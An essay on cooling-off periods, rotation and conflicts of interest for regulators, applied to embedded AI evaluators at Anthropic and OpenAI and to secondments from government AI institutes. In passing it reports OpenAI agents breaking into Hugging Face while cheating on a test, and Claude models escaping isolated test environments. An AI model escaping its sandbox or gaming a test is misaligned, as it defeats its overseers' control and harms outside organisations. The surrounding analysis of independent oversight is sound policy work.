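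| US federal post-employment law | Former officials who contact the government on someone else's behalf | One or two years, or for life on cases they worked on | Almost any job, and advice behind the scenes |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Former ministers and civil servants | Up to two years | Most jobs, on conditions such as no lobbying |

Section 206 penalises the audit firm. The auditor may take the executive post, but her old firm then cannot audit the company for a year. A company that wants to keep its audit firm therefore has a strong reason to make her wait. The SEC extended the rule to others who oversee financial reporting, such as the treasurer.

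The bank rule covers anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year at the agency. An examiner who breaks it can be fined or banned from the industry. Most members of a large bank's examination team are not senior examiners, so they can join the bank as soon as they resign.

The federal post-employment law restricts former officials' contact with their old agency more than it restricts where they can work. When Robert Khuzami, who had run enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients for a year. But he could advise his new colleagues on how to deal with the agency, according to *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* by the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group. An SEC newsletter justified the rule by pointing to how it would look if a division director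 left on Friday and contacted former staff for a client on Monday, which is a concern about the appearance of independence. After the year is over, former staff must still notify the SEC if they represent clients before it within two years of leaving, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

Until October 2025, the UK's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials on jobs they wanted to take within two years of leaving. It could recommend a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, but could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government then closed the committee. The Civil Service Commission took over the cases of senior officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over those of ministers. The government also said that ministers who seriously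 broke the rules would have to return their severance pay. Departments still decide the cases of more junior civil servants themselves.

### Why the hope of a job could make a regulator softer or tougher

The usual worry, which economists call the rent-seeking hypothesis, is that regulators go easy on companies that might hire them. The rival human capital hypothesis predicts that ambitious regulators will learn more and enforce the rules more strictly, because employers want people who know the rules and can apply them well. Two theoretical papers from 1995, by Che and by Salant, set out versions of this argument. If the human capital hypothesis is right, a cooling-off period removes a reason for regulators to do good work.

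Both predictions concern self-interest. A regulator can favour a prospective employer without knowing anyone there, and she may stop once the job is no longer available. Familiarity can matter in moves in either direction. Someone who arrives from the industry may already share its assumptions, and someone who leaves for it may have friends among the officials who now review her work. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, found the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. Their own concern seems closer to familiarity. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they argue that the movement of SEC division heads may expose regulators to cultural biases.

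A waiting period after someone leaves gives friendships time to fade, but it doesn't address the assumptions that new recruits bring to a watchdog. A look-back rule does, by barring recruits from reviewing their former employer for some time. US ethics rules generally keep federal employees out of cases involving someone they worked for in the past year, unless their agency allows it.

### Patent examiners and the law firms that hired them

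The clearest evidence of leniency towards future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018; figure from the 2024 revision) matched about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to those examiners' later employers.

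The patent office suits such a test because it allocates applications almost at random within each specialist group, so examiners cannot pick the easy ones from a favoured firm. Examiners have a lot of discretion, since busy supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without checking them closely. The cover sheet of every letter names the law firm, so the examiner knows which firm's application she is judging.

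Tabakovic and Wollmann estimated an equation of this form:

Patent granted = β × (this firm later hired this examiner) + examiner effect + firm effect + year effect

As in the audit studies, the effects give each examiner and each firm its own baseline, so β measures how much more often an examiner granted patents to the firm that later hired her than those baselines predict. It was 8.5 percentage points, compared with an average grant rate of 63%. Examiners who later left for law firms also had higher grant rates for other firms that might have hired them, by 5.0 points for firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer and by 2.3 points for firms elsewhere in the same city.

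Two further results suggest self-interest rather than familiarity. The favouritism was strongest in years when law firms hired many examiners, and they hired three times as many in 2005 as in 2009. Fondness for a firm would not have weakened because a recession reduced hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near the university they had attended, where they tended to find jobs, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. If attachment to a place were the cause, the stayers would probably have shown the same preference.

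Later patents cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often than others. Good applications should have produced the opposite pattern, so the finding is evidence against the explanation that examiners came to admire firms for their good applications, approved many on merit, and then applied to work there. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but it is hard to see why their errors would produce this pattern.

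Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results alone do not justify a cooling-off period. It could deter talented people from becoming examiners, and the prospect of a law-firm job may make examiners work harder even as it biases them. They also do not claim that examiners and firms made explicit deals, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same data.

It is also unclear how much a short wait would weaken the temptation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job at a law firm pays $50,000 a year more than anything else open to the examiner, and she expects to keep it for ten years. If the firm holds the offer open, a one-year wait reduces her gain from $500,000 to $450,000, leaving nine-tenths of the incentive. The wait would reduce the incentive much more if the firm hired someone else in the meantime, or if it mainly wanted her contacts, which lose value as her former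 colleagues move on.

### Securities lawyers who were tougher before they left

Lawyers at the SEC showed nearly the opposite pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had left for other employers. The *Journal of Accounting and Economics* published the paper in 2015 as *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues).

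deHaan and colleagues measured toughness in three ways: how much money the SEC collected, whether the Department of Justice brought criminal proceedings alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They could not usefully count wins, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement. A lawyer thinking about her next job might avoid charging the chief executive because doing so antagonises an influential person.

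In cases that involved damages, the lawyers who later joined law firms obtained more. For the group as a whole, there was no difference in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of charges against the chief executive. The gap was larger and more consistent among lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had obtained 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm at the median. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely in their cases, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. This fits the human capital hypothesis, because these firms have the most use for someone who knows how the SEC litigates.

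Able lawyers may win more cases and also get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and argued that whether effort or ability explains the results is not necessarily important for policy. That seems right for cooling-off periods. If lawyers work harder because they hope for a job offer, a ban would reduce that effort, and if the cause is ability, a ban would make it harder to recruit able people.

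There was also evidence on some measures, but not all, that lawyers who later joined specialist firms enforced less strictly if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm already employed many SEC alumni. Connections should matter most in these cases.

The study is also one of the few to test directly whether people bring an industry's sympathies with them. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairs, lawyers the SEC had hired from private law firms were no more lenient than the others. This is mildly reassuring about familiarity, but defending companies at a law firm is different from working for them directly, and a set this small could miss a modest effect.

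The larger gap is in what happened before the cases began, because a lenient lawyer could persuade the SEC not to bring charges, and the agency does not publish data on people it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before an investigation reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of such leniency in cases with heavy media coverage, where the SEC had less freedom not to charge, and found none.

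The patent and SEC results can both be true, because Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how an examiner treated the firm that hired her, while the main SEC comparison measured how tough a lawyer was on everyone. A reviewer could build a reputation for rigour with most organisations but be lenient with the one she hopes to join. The work also differs, since a large court case demonstrates a lawyer's skill, whereas a firm learns little about an examiner's skill from one more rejected application.

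Credit analysts rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, and some later join companies they rated. As Tabakovic and Wollmann report, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts of corporate debt gave higher ratings to their future employers, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Kempf (2015) found a bias of about the same size among analysts of another kind of debt, and also found that the analysts who left were more accurate overall. A ban on such moves would remove a small bias towards one company at the risk of losing some of the best analysts. Investors and rival agencies can check a credit rating, which probably limits how far an analyst can bend it, but fewer people can check an evaluation of an unreleased AI model.

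### What happened when US states made regulators wait

Unlike these studies, *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) tested cooling-off periods, using the state commissions that set electricity prices. Movement between these commissions and industry is common. The Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023) describes Jared Heern's study of the 818 commissioners who served from 2000 to 2020. A quarter had previously worked for utilities or fossil fuel companies, and half of the 473 whose later careers he could trace went to an industry they had regulated or to related work such as consulting.

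States adopted laws against such moves in different years, so Law and Long could compare electricity price changes between 1960 and 1996 in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that had not. The laws covered state employees in general and rarely mentioned utility commissioners, so states probably did not pass them because of electricity prices. Past price changes also did not predict which states adopted a law. If the laws made commissioners less friendly to utilities, prices should have fallen.

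The laws had no significant effect on household, commercial or industrial prices, averaged over all the years after adoption. When Law and Long looked at each year separately, industrial prices were about 5%, 7%, 6% and 9% lower in the first four years, and the effect then disappeared. Household and commercial prices did not change significantly in any year after adoption.

Even the temporary fall is smaller than it looks. Industrial prices in the adopting states were already 3–4% lower, on the same scale, in each of the five years before the law, although those differences were not statistically significant. Measured against those years, prices fell by between about 1% and 6%, and only the falls in the second and fourth years were statistically significant at the usual threshold.

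Law and Long suggest two reasons prices recovered. Electricity companies have thin margins, so regulators eventually have to let them pass on higher costs. Utilities may also have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions and lobbying. The initial fall in prices need not mean that regulators had become more independent, because large industrial customers could still hire former commissioners and may have gained the influence that utilities lost.

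The laws did change who served and for how long. Law and Long traced the later careers of 97 of the 129 commissioners who left between 1994 and 2005. Those whom state law barred from working on their old cases had served 3.2 years less than the others; the average was 6.6 years. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to work in the private sector afterwards. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), an earlier paper, found that commissioners in states with such laws also had less expertise. In both papers, Law and Long treat these effects as unintended drawbacks, since the laws make the job less attractive to people with good prospects elsewhere.

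This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only 97 people and the states may differ in other ways. The comparison of commissioners is also weaker than the comparison of prices, because it does not follow the same states before and after a law. But such laws could plausibly shorten careers. A ban on working on one's old cases gets wider with every case, so each extra year in office rules out more future jobs, whereas a fixed one-year wait stays the same however long someone serves.

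State legislators reacted differently to laws that delayed their move into lobbying. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman and colleagues, 2025), which the Cato Institute has summarised, found that about 15% fewer new candidates stood for office after such a law passed. Sitting legislators became 3.7 percentage points more likely to seek re-election, perhaps because leaving had become less rewarding. Waiting rules can therefore shorten or lengthen tenure, depending on their design. A rule that persuades reviewers to stay longer could reduce the self-interest threat but increase the familiarity threat.

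### People who move between AI developers, evaluators and governments

The organisations that build, test and oversee frontier AI models recruit from the same small group of people. Paul Christiano worked on AI safety at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and gave up his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Elizabeth Kelly moved the other way in 2025, from directing the US institute to a job at Anthropic.

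These moves show the drawback of a strict ban, because the institutes needed people who understood how developers work. They also show how little existing rules cover. The US rule on recent employers looks back one year, and Christiano had left OpenAI about three years before he joined the government, so the rule would more probably have applied to the Alignment Research Center and perhaps to Anthropic. The federal post-employment law lets an official join a developer but limits what she can later ask of the government on the developer's behalf.

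In Britain, one of ACOBA's last cases was that of Rishi Sunak, who had set up the UK institute as prime minister and became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. One of the committee's conditions barred him from lobbying the government for either company until two years after he left office. Most of the institute's staff are too junior for that kind of outside scrutiny, so their department would decide whether they had to wait before joining a developer.

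None of the government rules applies when someone leaves a private evaluator such as METR for a developer. The evaluator could try to write a waiting period into its employment contracts, but many evaluators and most of the leading US developers are in California, where most agreements not to take another job are void. A rule modelled on Section 206 could avoid this problem by restricting the developer instead. A developer that hired the head of an evaluation team could lose the right to use that evaluator's reports for a year. The employee could move freely, and the developer would have to decide whether the hire was worth losing the reports.

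### What California and Illinois require of AI auditors

Two state laws passed in 2026 set conditions for people who audit AI companies. Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance with its safety requirements.

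The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The audit report must name everyone who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. But the audit provisions set no limit on how many years the same firm or lead auditor may serve, and they require no waiting period before an auditor joins the developer or a former employee of the developer joins the audit.

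Disclosure may matter more in AI auditing than in financial auditing, because AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares. Someone who left a developer two years ago may still hold enough shares to care a great deal about an audit's result, and a longer waiting period would not change that. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm, so an individual auditor's shares seem to fall under the duty to disclose conflicts.

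California regulates the auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law, which from 2029 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with a state agency. It will probably not govern the Illinois audits, since those check compliance with another state's law. Its rules on individuals are more specific:

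- An auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit.
- An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with a material role in what the audit covers.
- An auditor may not evaluate systems or controls that she materially helped to design or run for the company.

Licensed accountants can satisfy these conditions by following their own profession's standards. The law doesn't require rotation and, like the one in Illinois, sets no waiting period after the audit, so an auditor can start discussing a job at the developer the day after she finishes.

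Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from joining an audited company for 12 months. Legislators dropped that ban but kept a narrower form of the look-back rule. If the aim is to prevent leniency, evidence from patent examiners and securities lawyers suggests they should have kept the ban instead, because examiners favoured their future employers while lawyers who came from private practice were no softer than their colleagues. The experience of the utility commissions is a reason to hesitate before restoring the ban, since it could deter experts and a new profession of AI auditors can't spare many. The agency that runs the register will be able to adopt further independence standards, so it could add a waiting period without a new law.

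## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the companies under private agreements, well before the Illinois and California laws take effect. Anthropic did so about one month after promising to, and OpenAI about two months after. These evaluators can see much more than someone who tests a finished model from outside. They may also spend months beside the people whose work they judge, which makes them more exposed to the familiarity threat than earlier outside testers were.

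### From a pledge to two sets of agreements

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. As a first step, he wanted developers to admit embedded evaluators with "employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents", according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge that day, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

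Both companies had recently lost control of some of their AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped test environments that should have had no internet connection and gained access to the systems of real organisations.

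At the end of September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their commitments included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, one page long, and does not explain how the review should work. A consultant's week-long reading of a developer's policies could arguably satisfy it. Amodei and Altman had promised something much more demanding.

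The companies and the evaluators then argued over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over this because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter asking for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

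Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR were working inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

The six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' internal design, or architecture, as exceptions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture details because the evaluators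 may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the need is great enough.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that the agreement defines in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

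The earlier terms were much more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the company's August risk report for METR under an agreement that predated the October announcement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They disclosed these terms and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and they had changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a reader cannot tell whether a reviewer who knows about a veto softens criticism in advance, and the new terms remove that reason for doubt.

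METR is the only outside evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that evaluators on the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on this tier and reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute. The highest tier adds access similar to an employee's.

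Anthropic decides which evaluators move up a tier. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship with the company. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it gives evaluators more independence as the relationship develops, whereas the accountants' rules treat a long relationship as a threat to independence. A newcomer on the lowest tier has a reason to please the developer, and rotating evaluation firms could replace an evaluator who can publish freely with one who needs permission.

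### The wall inside METR

Binding agreements prevent the embedded team from sharing what it learns with the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic. METR already had a system for such restrictions, with six levels of confidentiality ranging from public information to information kept within an internal silo (METR, 2026). The levels apply to unreleased models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding.

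The wall protects Anthropic's secrets and lets METR work for Anthropic's competitors, but it prevents one of the milder safeguards that IESBA suggests for long relationships, a review by someone outside the team. A METR colleague who has never met Anthropic's staff would be well placed to ask why the team accepted an explanation, but she cannot read the evidence. The six can check one another, but they share an office and may come to share assumptions. METR could partly solve this by putting a seventh person inside the wall who reads the team's evidence but works from METR's own office and does not deal with Anthropic's staff.

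### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate task. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who use them, will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and will conduct a second assessment of the company's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

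Apollo has published the most detail. The terms in the table come from its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six |
| Length | No end date reported | Four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed claims about specific models over agreed periods |
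| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Only staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible or unsafe to share, or that is intellectual property |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |

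OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI says assessors get "deep access", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved partway through training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying this gives assessors the evidence to find failures the company had not anticipated. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House accord.

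Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI chose credible partners and that the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but he objects that they do not meet Altman's separate pledge of embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz reads this omission as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge, although he hopes the pilot will be a step toward fulfilling it.

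Others criticised the restrictions on talking to staff. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays comments made to NPR, reports that assessors must involve OpenAI's management before a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list, and that they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argued that unrestricted interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in and has since left, said the company was treating auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks. OpenAI replied that no industry standard exists for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

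The reported terms support Mowshowitz on the pledge itself. OpenAI says assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, and it limits whom they may talk to and which models they study. OpenAI could still meet the pledge in a later phase. Its point about standards is fair, but Anthropic had no standard to follow either.

OpenAI's restrictions probably reduce familiarity, because evaluators who leave after four months and speak only to approved staff have less time to form friendships or to give approvals they later feel bound to defend. But they will also notice less. As when a newcomer replaces a veteran, they will report more problems than evaluators with fuller access only if familiarity would have led those evaluators to excuse a large share of what they noticed. They may also hear mainly the company's own view, since the approved staff may not include the people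 most likely to disagree with it.

### METR's ties to the companies it evaluates

Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. According to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, METR's staff include several other former employees of the leading developers, among them Joe Benton, who had just joined from Anthropic when Amodei proposed METR as an evaluator.

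Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics see a parallel with the conflicts of interest that have troubled accountancy and argue that only state regulation would be adequate. Under a look-back rule like California's for auditors, METR could not put someone who had just left a relevant post at Anthropic on the embedded team. The reported terms don't require such a wait, although METR could choose to follow one.

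A 12-month look-back rule would not affect Barnes or most of the others, who left the developers longer ago. It also would not affect friendships in a field where the same people have worked together at several organisations. The rule would therefore do little to reduce familiarity at METR, but permanently barring former employees would exclude much of the expertise that makes its evaluations useful.

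METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its highest priority. In a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, it promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain in its reports. Disclosure works better for shareholdings than for friendships, because readers can judge the size of a shareholding. METR also depends on donations and takes no funding from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees. It said in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. Its funding model avoids the fees that make leniency hard to interpret in auditing, although developers still give METR large amounts of free use of their models.

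The writer Kevin Bass claims the donations themselves create a conflict of interest. In a post with almost five million views, he argued that the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz said his Anthropic shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Bass named Coefficient Giving as one of the organisations, but Alexander Berger, who runs it, said the shares had not literally gone to it. Even if Bass is right about the funding, the conflict would be indirect, since METR's staff would not own the shares and METR has other donors. Familiarity is the more direct concern, because it can bias an evaluator who has no financial interest.

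METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence against leniency. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised the size, wording and framing of a survey Anthropic relied on and said the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. But METR wrote this before its staff had desks at the company, so the review is better evidence of how their existing ties affected them than of how daily contact might.

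### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the agreement with METR. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly.

Accenture also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that the companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

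This is mainly a self-interest threat, and auditing has a closer precedent for it than for METR's social ties. The EU limits the other services auditors may sell to their audit clients, partly because a firm that earns more from consulting than from the audit has a reason not to upset the client. A joint business group seems at least as close a connection as an ordinary consulting contract. It may also increase familiarity, since Accenture's staff could be judging the same Anthropic staff they work with as partners on another project.

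The argument for using Accenture is that few organisations can supply enough people to examine a frontier developer, and large consultancies can recruit and train them quickly. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which makes independence and transparency critical. Anthropic acknowledged that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and said it was discussing pilots in which non-profits would pay for their own work. It also says its partnerships with organisations other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture could answer the letter's objection by assigning a separate team to the evaluations and publishing how much it earns from Anthropic, but the joint group would still give the firm as a whole a stake in Anthropic's success.

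Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to an adviser than an auditor, even though it will publish some findings.

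### Fear of losing access

An evaluator who takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. When METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

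The two groups stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had gone missing. They praised the access OpenAI eventually provided. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

This admission is the most direct evidence of what might make evaluators lenient, and it points to public spirit rather than friendship. The groups wanted to protect a practice they believe makes AI safer, which gave them a reason to be careful about how they criticised OpenAI. That motive could be harder to resist than a fee, because someone who softens a sentence to preserve access for the next investigator can feel that she is serving the public. But the groups recognised the pressure and disclosed it, which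 nobody can do with an unconscious bias.

Rotation would reduce this pressure only partly. An evaluator who knows she must leave in two years has less reason to protect her own access, but she may still want the developer to admit her successor. A legal duty to admit evaluators would do more, because developers could not then stop admitting them in response to harsh reports.

The pressure matters more when standards are vague. NPR quotes Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, on how hard it is to know whether test results are a good guide to a model's behaviour outside the test. When a result has several reasonable interpretations, an evaluator has to choose one. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, auditors favoured the client when the accounting rules were similarly unclear.

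### How long an evaluator may stay

The only fixed length in the reported terms is Apollo's four months at OpenAI, which limits a single assignment. OpenAI has said it wants longer-term engagements to follow. None of the reported terms at either company caps how many years an evaluator may serve, requires rotation, or makes an evaluator wait before taking a job at the developer, though the full agreements may contain unreported clauses. Apollo's published conflict-of-interest norms exclude anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, but that rule does not cover an evaluator whose only conflict is having worked inside the organisation for years.

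Anthropic's comparison of its outside evaluators with bank examiners would suggest a limit on how long each evaluator stays, since US agencies rotate the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get teams of rotating examiners, whereas METR has six people. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. If he is right, they will have to rely on summaries written by Anthropic's staff and will have little time to test whether those summaries are reliable.

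Some of the trade-secret protections that developers want could keep evaluators at one company for longer. One person told Reuters that the companies and evaluators were discussing a ban on working at two developers at once, and having the developer's employees observe embedded teams. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if either company has adopted such a ban, it presumably applies to individual evaluators rather than to METR as a whole.

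Suppose METR wants an evaluator at Anthropic to swap places with a colleague at OpenAI. A ban on working inside both companies at once would prevent them from shadowing each other for a few weeks before the handover. A developer worried about secrets would probably also want a gap between the two jobs, since the evaluator would still remember confidential information from the first. Each swap would then leave both posts empty for a while, giving METR a good reason to leave people where they are. Bringing in someone from outside would avoid the gap, but few people have the skills.

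A ban would also stop evaluators from comparing two developers firsthand. Someone who splits her week between them can notice that one company accepts a practice that would alarm the other, and noticing such things is much of the purpose of a fresh look. However, exclusive evaluators might get more access, since Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture because evaluators may work elsewhere. The case for having the developer's staff observe the team is weaker, because employees are less likely to criticise their employer in front of a colleague. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

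METR could rotate the embedded team without involving another developer. If it replaced two of the six each year, nobody would stay for more than three years, and two members would always be in their first year. But the two who left would still know Anthropic's secrets, and METR would have to find them work that did not involve OpenAI, Google or Meta, all of which it also evaluates.

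## Seconding staff from government AI institutes to developers

A government body that tests AI models could lend an employee to a developer for a year, with her return date set from the start, and continue to pay and promote her. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's researchers at Anthropic, also keep their own employer, so the main difference is who directs the work. An embedded evaluator investigates the developer for an outside body, while a secondee normally does the host's work under the host's managers, as IESBA requires when an audit firm lends staff to a client.

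A secondee may learn more than an evaluator about how a safety team makes its decisions, because she helps make them. That also makes her a weaker check. If she helps write a risk report and then returns to an institute that assesses the same model, she faces a self-review threat as well as a familiarity threat.

### What the British and American institutes do now

Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before release under voluntary agreements and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It has no legal power to make developers hand over a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting skilled people despite paying less than the private sector, but warns that it relies on developers' goodwill.

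That goodwill failed in September 2026. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The institute got its access back after 17 days and has since tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that the model solved a cyberattack exercise in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using $50 of computing. The institute had planned to use that exercise for months.

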